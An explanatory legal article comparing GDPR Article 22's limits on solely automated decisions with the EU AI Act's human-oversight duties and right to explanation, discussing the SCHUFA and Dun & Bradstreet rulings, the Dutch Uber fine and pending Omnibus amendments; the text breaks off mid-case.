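# Confusing the EU AI Act with GDPR Article 22 on fully automated decisions

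## The claim and the two laws behind it

The European Union's general limit on fully automated decisions comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and it has exceptions. People often say that a newer law, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), bans such decisions or gives everyone the right to have a human decide, but it does neither. The AI Act requires companies to build certain risky systems so that people can oversee them, and it adds a right to an explanation. It prohibits acting on a system's output alone only in a few narrow settings.

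The decisions at issue are solely automated, which means that no human plays a meaningful part in deciding about a person. For example, a bank's software turns down a loan application without anyone at the bank looking at it, or a recruiter's software rejects a candidate before anyone reads the CV. Both laws can apply to such a case at once, which probably explains much of the confusion.

### What each law covers

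The GDPR, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), dates from 27 April 2016 and has applied since 25 May 2018. It applies to the processing of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data. The data subject is the person the data describe. These rules cover AI along with every other way of handling personal data, which is why the law firm Freshfields calls the GDPR technology-neutral in *EU AI Act unpacked #18* (2024).

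The AI Act came eight years later. According to the chronology on europeansources.info, the European Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024, the Council (the member states' governments) followed on 21 May, and both signed it on 13 June. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The first prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025, and the general date of application was 2 August 2026. The EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems in July 2026, and they have yet to begin.

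The second law, the AI Act, applies to AI systems. It defines these, roughly, as machine-based systems that work with some degree of autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. *Article 2 Scope* includes importers, distributors and some product manufacturers, but the two main roles are provider and deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, such as a bank or an employer, uses the system in its professional work. The Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it.

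The two laws overlap, but each covers cases the other does not. Suppose a lender's computer refuses every applicant who has missed two payments in the past year. The AI Act's preamble excludes this kind of software from the definition of an AI system because it follows a fixed rule written by a person. The GDPR still applies, because the refusal is an automated decision based on personal data. Conversely, an AI component that monitors a lift's brakes can be a high-risk system under the AI Act even if it processes no personal data.

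The Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay* pointed out another mismatch in 2022, when the Act was still a proposal. The duties for high-risk systems apply even where the software only recommends and a human takes the final decision. This counts against the popular claim, because a law meant to ban decisions without a human would probably make its main duties depend on whether a human decides.

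The same analysis maps the AI Act's roles onto the GDPR's. The deployer (called the "user" in the proposal) will generally be the GDPR controller once the system is in use, because it decides what to do with people's data. The provider is more likely to be a controller earlier, while it trains and tests the system on personal data. A bank that buys a scoring tool is therefore usually both deployer and controller, and has duties under both laws for the same loan decision. If it builds the tool itself, it is also the provider.

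The two laws are also enforced separately. National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. In cross-border cases, they work through a "one-stop shop", in which one authority takes the lead, and through the European Data Protection Board, which includes them all. The AI Act relies on market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that polices unsafe products, and on the AI Office inside the European Commission. Under the July 2026 amendments (official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database), the AI Office alone supervises systems that run on a general-purpose AI model from the same company, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. There are exceptions, including one that leaves many systems from financial institutions to national authorities.

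Countries give the national role to different regulators. Freshfields reported in late 2024 that Germany had chosen its telecoms and energy regulator to play a central part, while some other states were giving the job to their data protection authority. Where the market surveillance and data protection authorities are separate, a person who complains to the former that "no human looked at my application" may well have gone to a body that cannot enforce Article 22.

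The AI Act also gives individuals much less than the GDPR, which grants them a broad set of rights. Freshfields reads the Act as containing product-safety provisions and, "with some exceptions", no rights for individuals. *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an online summary of the amended law, lists two exceptions, neither of which is a right to a human decision: people may complain to a market surveillance authority (Article 85) and may obtain an explanation of certain decisions (Article 86).

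| | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | April 2016 | June 2024 |
| Applies | Since 25 May 2018 | In stages from 2 February 2025; general date 2 August 2026; main high-risk duties later |
| Trigger | Processing of personal data | Marketing, putting into service or using an AI system |
| Binds | Controllers, and the processors who handle data for them | Providers and deployers, also importers, distributors and some manufacturers |
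| Enforcers | Data protection authorities | Market surveillance authorities; the AI Office for some systems |
| Top fines for companies | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices; €15 million or 3% for most other duties |
| Gives the individual | Access, correction, erasure, objection, and protection from solely automated decisions | A complaint, and an explanation of some decisions |

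### Data rights and product safety

The differences in the table reflect the two laws' different purposes. In the side-by-side chart in *EU AI Act*, Müge Fazlioglu, a researcher at the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the GDPR as directly enshrining people's rights over their data. Fazlioglu describes the AI Act as a product-safety regulation that mixes a concern for individual rights into organisations' duties. The legal scholar Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, also calls the Act product-safety legislation at heart.

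Product-safety law has a familiar routine in Europe. Before a manufacturer sells a lift or a medical device, it has to show that the product meets set requirements, and the authorities can later order a recall. The AI Act carries this routine over to software and sorts systems by risk:

- Some practices it prohibits outright. The list has no general entry for solely automated decisions.
- High-risk systems are lawful under the Act, but they attract its main duties, such as risk management, documentation and human oversight.
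- Certain other systems, chatbots for example, carry duties of disclosure.
- Most of what remains faces few specific duties or none.

An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a product that EU safety law already regulates, a safety component of such a product, or a system that serves a purpose listed in Annex III. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the Annex III purposes. Most credit-scoring and hiring tools fall under Annex III. A provider can keep a listed system out of the high-risk category by documenting that it poses no significant risk of harm, unless the system profiles people.

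The contrast between rights and products is slightly oversimplified. The GDPR also has risk-based rules, which require a controller to assess the impact in advance when processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The AI Act rests in part on Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the data protection article that also supports the GDPR. In the final text, however, the legislators relied on Article 16 only for a few rules on police use of AI, such as those on facial recognition in public places. For a bank or an employer, the product-safety description still fits well. It also explains why the Act covers whether a system is fit to sell and use, while the GDPR governs whether a bank may decide about a particular applicant without a human.

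### A rule older than the AI Act

The limit on automated decisions is older than the GDPR. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, traces it to France's 1978 data protection law, which barred public bodies and private firms from judging a person's conduct solely on an automated profile. Hardly any other country copied the idea until the EU took it up, first in a 1990 Commission proposal and then in the 1995 Data Protection Directive.

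The Commission gave two reasons at the time. The first was that people should have some part in decisions that matter to them, which they lose when an institution decides from their "data shadow" alone. The second was that a computer's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility.

Article 15 of the directive required member states to grant every person a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing (European Union, 1995). The right covered decisions that had legal or other significant effects and evaluated personal aspects such as "performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability, conduct", with exceptions for contracts and decisions authorised by law. Article 12 added a right to know the logic involved in such decisions, so the idea of an explanation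 is not new either.

A directive works through national legislation. Bygrave pointed out that Article 15 did not itself prohibit anything. A state could either let people object to an automated decision, which stood if nobody objected, or forbid such decisions in principle.

Twenty-one years later the wording reappeared, with changes, in the GDPR. Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives the data subject a right not to face decisions that rest "solely on automated processing" (profiling counts) and have legal or similarly significant effects. It drops the earlier requirement that the processing evaluate personal aspects. Because the GDPR is a regulation, it also applies directly, without a national law to implement it. *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, a book chapter that compares the two versions, finds the protection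 in Article 22 stronger on its face. Readers looking up the article need an EU text, because the United Kingdom has replaced Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D, according to *Automated individual decision-making*.

EU law had contained a rule on solely automated decisions for almost 29 years when the AI Act entered into force, so the legislators did not need to add one.

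### How the two laws fit together

The text of the AI Act shows that EU lawmakers chose not to replace GDPR Article 22 with a new rule. Article 2(7) provides that the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR or three related laws, including the directive that governs police use of personal data.

The sentence has two exceptions, and neither concerns automated decisions. Article 4a lets companies process sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Article 59 allows some reuse of personal data in regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test environments, but only if the testing leads to no decisions affecting the people concerned.

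Older commentaries quote Article 2(7) in slightly different words. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, for example, reproduces the original 2024 text, which refers to Article 10(5) where the current text refers to Article 4a. The AI Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, changed the reference when it moved and widened the rule on bias. The part about the GDPR did not change. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the AI Omnibus was one part of a package that the Commission published on 19 November 2025. Another part, the Data Omnibus, would amend the GDPR, including Article 22, but it is not yet law.

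The plainest statement is in Recital 10 of the preamble, which the European Commission reproduces in its online AI Act Explorer. It confirms that data subjects keep all their existing rights, including "the rights related to solely automated individual decision-making, including profiling". Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but create no duties of their own, so Recital 10 adds no legal force to Article 2(7). But it is hard to reconcile with the view that the AI Act took over the subject of fully automated decisions.

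Recital 63 addresses the opposite mistake of treating approval under the AI Act as enough to make a system's use lawful. In the European Commission's text, classifying a system as high-risk does not indicate that its use is lawful under other EU or national law, such as data protection law. The recital adds that the Act gives no legal ground for processing personal data unless it specifically provides one.

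According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Europe's data protection bodies suggested in 2021 that GDPR compliance be a precondition for the CE mark, the sign that a product may enter the European market. Under the final Act, the provider of a high-risk system that processes personal data only has to state in its declaration of conformity that the system complies with the GDPR. The provider can hardly vouch for what its customers do afterwards. A bank may buy a scoring tool with all the required paperwork and then let it refuse applicants without human review. Whether the bank may do that depends on Article 22, and the bank, as controller, is responsible for complying with it.

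## How to tell whether GDPR Article 22 forbids a decision

Article 22 forbids a decision only when several conditions coincide. Anyone checking a particular case can take them in this order:

1. Is there a decision about a person? If not, Article 22 does not apply.
2. Does the decision rest solely on automated processing? If a human plays a meaningful part, Article 22 does not apply.
3. Does it have legal effects for the person, or affect them in a similarly significant way? If not, Article 22 does not apply.
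4. Does an exception cover it (a contract, an authorising law or explicit consent)? If not, the decision is unlawful.
5. Are the required safeguards in place? If not, the exception does not help.
6. Does the decision use special categories of data, such as health data? If so, stricter conditions apply.

A decision that falls outside Article 22 still has to comply with the rest of the GDPR. For example, the controller needs a legal basis for using the data.

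### A decision about a person

The GDPR does not define "decision", but a profile that nobody acts on is generally not one. Article 22 protects only human beings, so a limited company cannot rely on it when a bank's software rejects the company's loan application.

Identifying who made a decision is harder when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on this question on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to erase entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers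 made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. Its main reason was that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. The agency would not owe OQ the information the GDPR requires about automated decisions. The lender would owe it but usually could not supply it, because lenders seldom know how an agency calculates a score.

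The Court did not define "draws strongly". It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases when the applicant had a low score. A lender that turns down nearly everyone below a cut-off therefore closely matches the facts of the case. It is much less clear whether the ruling applies when a lender weighs the score against income and existing debts, and sometimes lends despite a poor score. The judgment also leaves a practical problem with human review, because the agency cannot grant the loan and the lender cannot recalculate the score.

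### Based solely on automated processing

A company can try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes. Under joint guidelines from European data protection authorities in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and should consider all the relevant data. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), took the same position in draft guidance in March 2025. The draft requires reviewers to have real power to overrule the algorithm and to use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

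A recruiter who confirms 400 automated rejections in an hour has nine seconds for each candidate, which is hardly enough to read a CV. That recruiter probably adds nothing to the decision, whatever their job title. A low rate of disagreement is weaker evidence of an empty review, because a reviewer may agree with an accurate system after looking properly. Other useful evidence includes what the reviewer sees besides the score, and whether overruling it takes extra work or a manager's permission. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, a compliance blog post from December 2026, describes the borderline case of a recruiter who can reject with one click and rarely has a reason to disagree with the algorithm.

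A human who reviews a case only after the person affected complains has not taken part in the original decision, so that decision is still solely automated. The later review counts as a safeguard. A decision is also solely automated if the only people involved designed the software or typed in the data, because none of them assessed the individual case.

Using an algorithm does not by itself bring a decision under Article 22, though people also make the mistake of assuming it does. A caseworker who reads the file, treats a score as one factor among several and reaches their own judgment has made a human decision. After SCHUFA, however, the score itself may need a separate check under Article 22.

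### Legal or similarly significant effects

A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or legal status, for example by ending a contract or refusing a welfare benefit. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and e-recruiting without human intervention.

Most everyday automation does not meet this threshold. Little depends on what a spam filter blocks or which film a service recommends. PPC Land says the same of most targeted advertising, because the choice of advert generally has no significant effect on the person who sees it. The 2018 guidelines allow for exceptions, such as adverts that exploit a known vulnerability. For example, a gambling firm might target people it knows are in financial trouble.

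### The three exceptions

Article 22(2) lists three situations in which a controller may take a solely automated decision with significant effects.

- **Contract.** The decision must be necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller. Saving money is not enough. Under the 2018 guidelines, a decision is not necessary if the controller has an effective and less intrusive way to reach the same goal. The guidelines do accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist.
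- **Authorising law.** EU or national law must permit the decision and must itself contain suitable safeguards. The preamble mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion. In SCHUFA, the only candidate was a provision of Germany's data protection act, and the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about its validity.
- **Explicit consent.** The person must agree expressly and freely. A clause buried in the terms and conditions fails this requirement. Consent is also doubtful in hiring, because an applicant who refuses may fear losing the job.

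The list does not include the controller's "legitimate interests". Companies rely on this ground for much of their ordinary data processing and may wrongly assume that it also covers automated decisions.

### Safeguards and sensitive data

If the controller relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires it to let the person at least obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The person also has a separate GDPR right to an explanation, which the Court of Justice spelled out in its 2025 judgment on Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

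This is probably where the idea of a general "right to a human decision" comes from. The actual right is narrower, because it applies only to decisions that the controller was allowed to automate, and the human who steps in may reach the same result as the software. PPC Land reports that almost 40% of Dutch residents in a survey by the AP were unaware that they could ask for a human to step in.

A company that has no exception cannot make the decision lawful by adding an appeal form. Controllers sometimes make this mistake, treating the safeguards as a substitute for an exception.

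Special categories of data include health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. Article 22(4) bars automated decisions based on them unless the person has given explicit consent or a law permits the use for reasons of substantial public interest. Both exceptions also require suitable safeguards. An insurer that automatically sets premiums from medical records therefore cannot rely on the contract exception alone. Deleting the obvious fields may not be enough, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 (case C-184/20) that data which indirectly reveal such facts also belong to the special categories.

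### A prohibition or a right to invoke

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether Article 22 prohibits these decisions or only lets people object to them. If it only lets them object, a company may automate the decisions until somebody complains. If it is a prohibition, a decision that no exception covers is unlawful from the start, even if the person never learns that it was automated.

The text favours reading Article 22 as a right to object rather than a prohibition. It grants a "right not to be subject" to a decision, and it stands in the chapter on the data subject's rights, directly after the right to object. On the same day in 2016, the EU adopted a directive on police data that expressly requires member states to prohibit such decisions, so the legislators evidently could have written Article 22 as a prohibition too. Bygrave also pointed out that the 1995 rule Article 22 replaced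 had let member states choose between a prohibition and a right to object.

The structure of Article 22 suggests that it forbids these decisions by default, rather than only giving people a right to object. Requiring explicit consent would make little sense if a company could make the decision anyway until the person objected. People covered by an exception can already demand human intervention, so a right to object would give everyone else hardly more protection. The preamble also lists the cases in which such decision-making "should be allowed", which implies that it is otherwise forbidden. And a right to object is of little use to people who do not know that a decision was automated.

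In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice described Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which a person need not invoke individually. The Court used this point again later in the judgment, when it reasoned that SCHUFA would automatically be in breach of the prohibition if the German provision proved invalid. That makes the point harder to dismiss as an aside, even though the Wiesbaden court had asked what counts as a decision. After this judgment, a national court would need a strong reason to read Article 22 as merely a right to object.

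South Korea takes a different approach. EDPB (2026), an announcement by the European Data Protection Board, notes that the country's amended privacy law gives people a right to refuse an automated decision, or to request an explanation, if the decision significantly affects their rights or obligations. A right to refuse takes effect only when the individual uses it.

### Uber and the 2027 recruitment action

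The largest recent case under Article 22 involves Uber. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary the EDPB posted on 8 October 2026, reports that the Dutch data protection authority (AP) found Uber had violated the prohibition of fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them (Article 13). Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

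The case began in France, where the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained on behalf of 171 drivers. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers it had flagged for possible fraud. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and, according to the AP, permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low.

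The French data protection authority, CNIL, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the AP treated the deactivations as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention" in making them. The effect was significant because a blocked driver could not take rides or earn money through the platform. Temporary suspensions counted as well as permanent ones, so a decision can be significant even if the company later reverses it.

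Uber disputes part of this, according to Sterling's Reuters report *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, which dates the decision to 17 August 2026. Uber said that its policies include human reviews and a chance to dispute suspensions, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate, because low ratings had led to only 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021. If humans did decide on every permanent removal, that part of the AP's case would fail. The chance to dispute a suspension afterwards is a weaker defence, since it does not put a human into the original decision.

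An earlier Dutch case shows how a court may test such a defence. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's claim that staff had reviewed the deactivation of several drivers accused of fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown that the human role was much more than symbolic.

All the conduct covered by the 2026 fine ended before the EU adopted the AI Act. The AP needed only the GDPR, and it did not have to establish whether Uber's software counted as AI.

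PPC Land lists several smaller cases, most of them about credit checks. In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority ruled that certain automated credit scores were unlawful under Article 22. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

On 11 November 2026, the European Data Protection Board chose automated decision-making in recruitment, including AI-driven tools, as the topic of its next joint enforcement action, which will start during 2027. According to the Board's announcement, the action covers automated candidate screening and focuses on the GDPR right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access. National authorities join voluntarily.

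### The proposed change to Article 22

The Data Omnibus, the Commission's pending proposal of November 2025, would rewrite the article.

The Commission's text drops the phrase about a right and allows a decision with legal or similarly significant effects to be based solely on automated processing only where one of the three existing exceptions applies. This new opening still limits what controllers may do, and it arguably fits the prohibition reading better than the old one. The text also widens the contract exception, which would apply even if a human could take the decision, and this change matters more in practice.

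The Commission says it proposed the change for legal certainty, and the present wording does cause a difficulty. A human could take almost any decision about a contract, so on a very strict reading the contract exception would hardly ever apply. The Commission has also said it does not intend the proposal to weaken protection, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate of 22 June.

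Critics think the Commission's changes to Article 22 are substantive. If a fully automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even when a human could have made it, lenders or employers could rely on the contract exception far more often. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, counts the architecture of Article 22 among the core structural elements of the GDPR. It welcomed the apparent removal of the Commission's changes from the Council's first draft, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February.

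The clause about humans was in the Council's text again by June, at least in the preamble. Recital 38 of the 22 June draft is easy to misread, because plain-text copies run the deleted and the added words together. With the two separated, the recital appears to make two changes to the Commission's version and to leave its clarification about contracts in place:

- It restores the statement that people have a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision.
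- It deletes the general sentence that such decisions "are allowed when specific conditions are met".
- It keeps the clarification. The fact that a decision "could also be taken by a human" would not prevent a controller from automating it.

The sentence about humans has a new capital letter at the start, which suggests that the drafters shortened it rather than deleting it. The recital then requires the less intrusive option when several automated solutions are equally effective. This compares automated solutions only with each other, so a human reviewer would not count as the less intrusive alternative.

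The clause may have returned before June, or it may have stayed in the preamble throughout. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note of 11 June from the member state chairing the talks, describes recital 38 as unchanged from the previous draft. The note's long list of GDPR simplifications omits Article 22, so the chair may have seen the change as a minor clarification. The note also reports that many governments were uneasy about amending basic GDPR concepts without an impact assessment.

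PPC Land's suggestion that the Uber case would have looked different under the Commission's wording is only partly true. Uber would no longer have faced the objection that a human could have decided, but it would still have had to show that the automated deactivations were necessary for its contracts with drivers, and to have the safeguards in place. The finding about insufficient information rests on a different article.

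The Council did not adopt the June draft as its position. It took the item off its agenda after Germany and seven other states asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an update from the Czech industry association AAVIT. The governments agreed on a mandate on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* links to the agreed text, document 14756/26. That document contains the Council's current wording on Article 22, which may differ from the June draft because the governments had four months to revise it.

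The European Parliament has yet to settle its position. A joint draft report from its civil liberties and industry committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). In *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), Cornelißen cites Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) and expects Parliament's position around February 2027. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a common text. Until an amendment takes effect, controllers must follow Article 22 as adopted in 2016.

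## What the AI Act requires on human oversight and explanation

The AI Act's oversight duties and right to an explanation apply only to high-risk systems. Anyone who says that the Act guarantees a human check on a decision therefore has to show that the system behind it is high-risk and that the oversight duties have taken effect. For credit and hiring tools, those duties begin on 2 December 2027.

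### When a system is high-risk

A system is high-risk either because of EU product-safety law or because of a use listed in Annex III. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the product route applies only if the product also needs a third-party assessment before sale. The eight areas of Annex III are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

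Within each area, only the listed uses count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call the list exhaustive and give a tool that assesses only companies for credit as an example of a use outside it.

A system stays in the category even if a human makes the final decision. Under the draft guidelines, only the provider's intended purpose for the system matters, so a provider cannot exempt a tool that ranks job applicants just by requiring a recruiter to approve the list. The Act set the Commission a deadline of 2 February 2026 for the guidelines, but they are not yet final, and Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, expects the finished version by the end of the year.

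The exemption for Annex III systems without a significant risk of harm, in Article 6(3), covers only minor tasks. A system must meet at least one of four conditions, which the draft guidelines illustrate:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of finished human work, for example by flagging contradictions in it.
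- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as inconsistent grading by a teacher, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim.

The Commission reads these conditions narrowly. A system goes beyond a procedural task if it scores or ranks the material, or labels documents "useful" and "less useful", and it goes beyond preparatory work if it recommends an outcome in a specific case. A provider also cannot split a hiring tool into small modules and exempt each one if together they materially influence the decision. The provider assesses for itself whether its system meets the conditions, but it has to register the system.

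A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. The AI Act borrows the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as someone's economic situation or performance at work. Merely grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. Consumer credit scoring almost certainly is, so a provider cannot claim the exemption by arguing that the score is only a minor input to a human decision.

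The draft guidelines also give the example of an employer that uses AI to spot deviations from its past hiring decisions. This use could meet the third condition, but the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. It stays high-risk because it is profiling the recruiters.

### What the provider and the deployer must do

Article 14 puts the first duty on the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which the deployer uses it.

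The system must reach the deployer in a form that enables the people assigned to oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
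- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely

Article 14 requires the provider to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, but it sets no test of whether they resist it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page states that the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works, though it remains free to organise its own staff. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority. It must also keep the automatic logs that it controls, generally for at least six months. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already bind it under financial services law.

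The AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers of Annex III systems that make decisions about people, or help make them, must also tell those people that they are subject to the system. Without that notice, a rejected applicant may never know that a system was used, or that they could ask about it.

### Oversight without a human decision in every case

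The general part of Article 14 requires systems to be built so that people "can" effectively oversee them. It does not require a human to make or approve each decision. The overseer must be able to override the system "in any particular situation", but may leave most outputs alone.

Suppose a lender's system decides on 5,000 applications a day. Two trained employees watch the refusal rates, examine unusual cases, and can reverse any decision or halt the system. This arrangement could satisfy the wording of Article 14, even though nobody opens most of the files. Whether Article 22 of the GDPR permits the refusals is a separate question.

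Other parts of the text support this reading. Article 14(4) mentions automation bias "in particular" for systems that inform or advise a human decision-maker, which implies that the article also covers systems that do not. Article 14(5) requires human confirmation before anyone acts on certain outputs, a provision that would hardly be necessary if the general rule already required a human decision each time.

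The best argument that the Act requires human review of each case is that oversight must match a system's risk and setting, so some systems may need it. It is hard to see how anyone could effectively oversee an AI system that assesses asylum claims by monitoring only its average results. But that requirement would depend on the particular system, and it might not apply to a loan or hiring tool. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on how Articles 14 and 26 apply in practice.

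### Where the AI Act restricts reliance on a system's output

The AI Act does place some limits on automated decisions. Four provisions, all in policing or biometric identification, restrict what people may do based on a system's output.

**Predicting crime from a profile.** Article 5(1)(d) prohibits using AI to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime, based solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. "Solely" refers to the evidence behind the prediction, so unlike a ban on decisions made without a human, this ban still applies when a police officer reviews and signs the prediction. It does not apply to AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. According to the preamble, the ban also does not cover analysis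 that does not profile individuals, such as using known smuggling routes to predict where customs officers might find drugs.

The Act prohibits police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places except for a few purposes, including finding abduction victims, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in certain serious crimes. Even when the use is lawful, Article 5(3) bars any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person that is based solely on the system's output.

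**Searching recorded footage.** Article 26(10) repeats that limit for "post" remote biometric identification, in which the police run faces from recordings through a database. They generally need authorisation from a court or similar authority within 48 hours at the latest, except for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. The limit on decisions still applies when authorisation is not needed.

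Articles 5(3) and 26(10) of the AI Act add to data protection law. The 2016 directive on police data already bans solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects, but it lets EU or national law authorise them with safeguards. The two AI Act rules, as worded, contain no such exception.

Article 14(5) requires a two-person check for remote biometric identification systems, including those used by private deployers where the law permits them. The deployer may take no "action or decision" based on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If a stadium lawfully used face recognition to spot banned fans, its guards could not turn someone away on the system's match alone. The check does not cover one-to-one verification, such as comparing a traveller's face with their passport photo.

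The exception to Article 14(5) is wide because it covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the fields in which authorities are most likely to use such systems. EU or national lawmakers can drop the two-person check in these fields if they consider it disproportionate. The police would still have to comply with Article 26(10), but that limit refers only to law enforcement authorities, so it might not apply to an immigration office.

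Of the four rules, only the two in Article 5 apply today. They have applied since 2 February 2025. None of the four covers an ordinary decision about a loan, a job or a welfare benefit.

### The right to an explanation in Article 86

For those ordinary decisions, the AI Act offers an explanation. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can ask for one if three things are true:

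- A deployer took a decision about them on the basis of the output of a high-risk Annex III system. Systems for critical infrastructure do not count.
- The decision has legal effects or similarly significantly affects them.
- They consider that it has an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights.

A person requests an explanation under Article 86 from the deployer, not the provider. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article does not entitle the person to a new decision or to a human decision-maker.

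Unlike GDPR Article 22, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. A loan officer who considers a credit score and then refuses the loan has decided "on the basis of" the score, at least in part. It is unclear how large that part must be. The preamble is stricter than the article. In the text on DATUREX's *Recital 171* page, the right to an explanation arises where the decision is "based mainly upon the output". If "mainly" is the test, an official who treats a score as one factor among ten may owe no explanation. A court could use the recital to choose between the two readings.

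The right has other gaps. If a provider uses the exemption for minor tasks, the system is not high-risk and nobody can invoke Article 86. EU or national law may also make exceptions. The Act's list of breaches that carry its standard fines does not include Article 86, so penalties depend largely on national rules. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can now fine breaches outside that list.

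The Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center (2025) wrote a manual for Austria's social affairs ministry that covers how businesses should respond to Article 86 requests.

### The GDPR's right to an explanation

Article 86(3) limits the new right to cases where EU law does not already provide it. The main existing source is GDPR Article 15(1)(h), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

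A mobile phone operator refused a person known as CK a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated CK's finances as too weak. Yet the information the agency gave CK suggested a very good credit standing. The agency relied on trade secrecy to avoid disclosing more. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, considered the duty fulfilled. CK went back to court, and the Vienna administrative court asked the Court of Justice how much the agency had to reveal.

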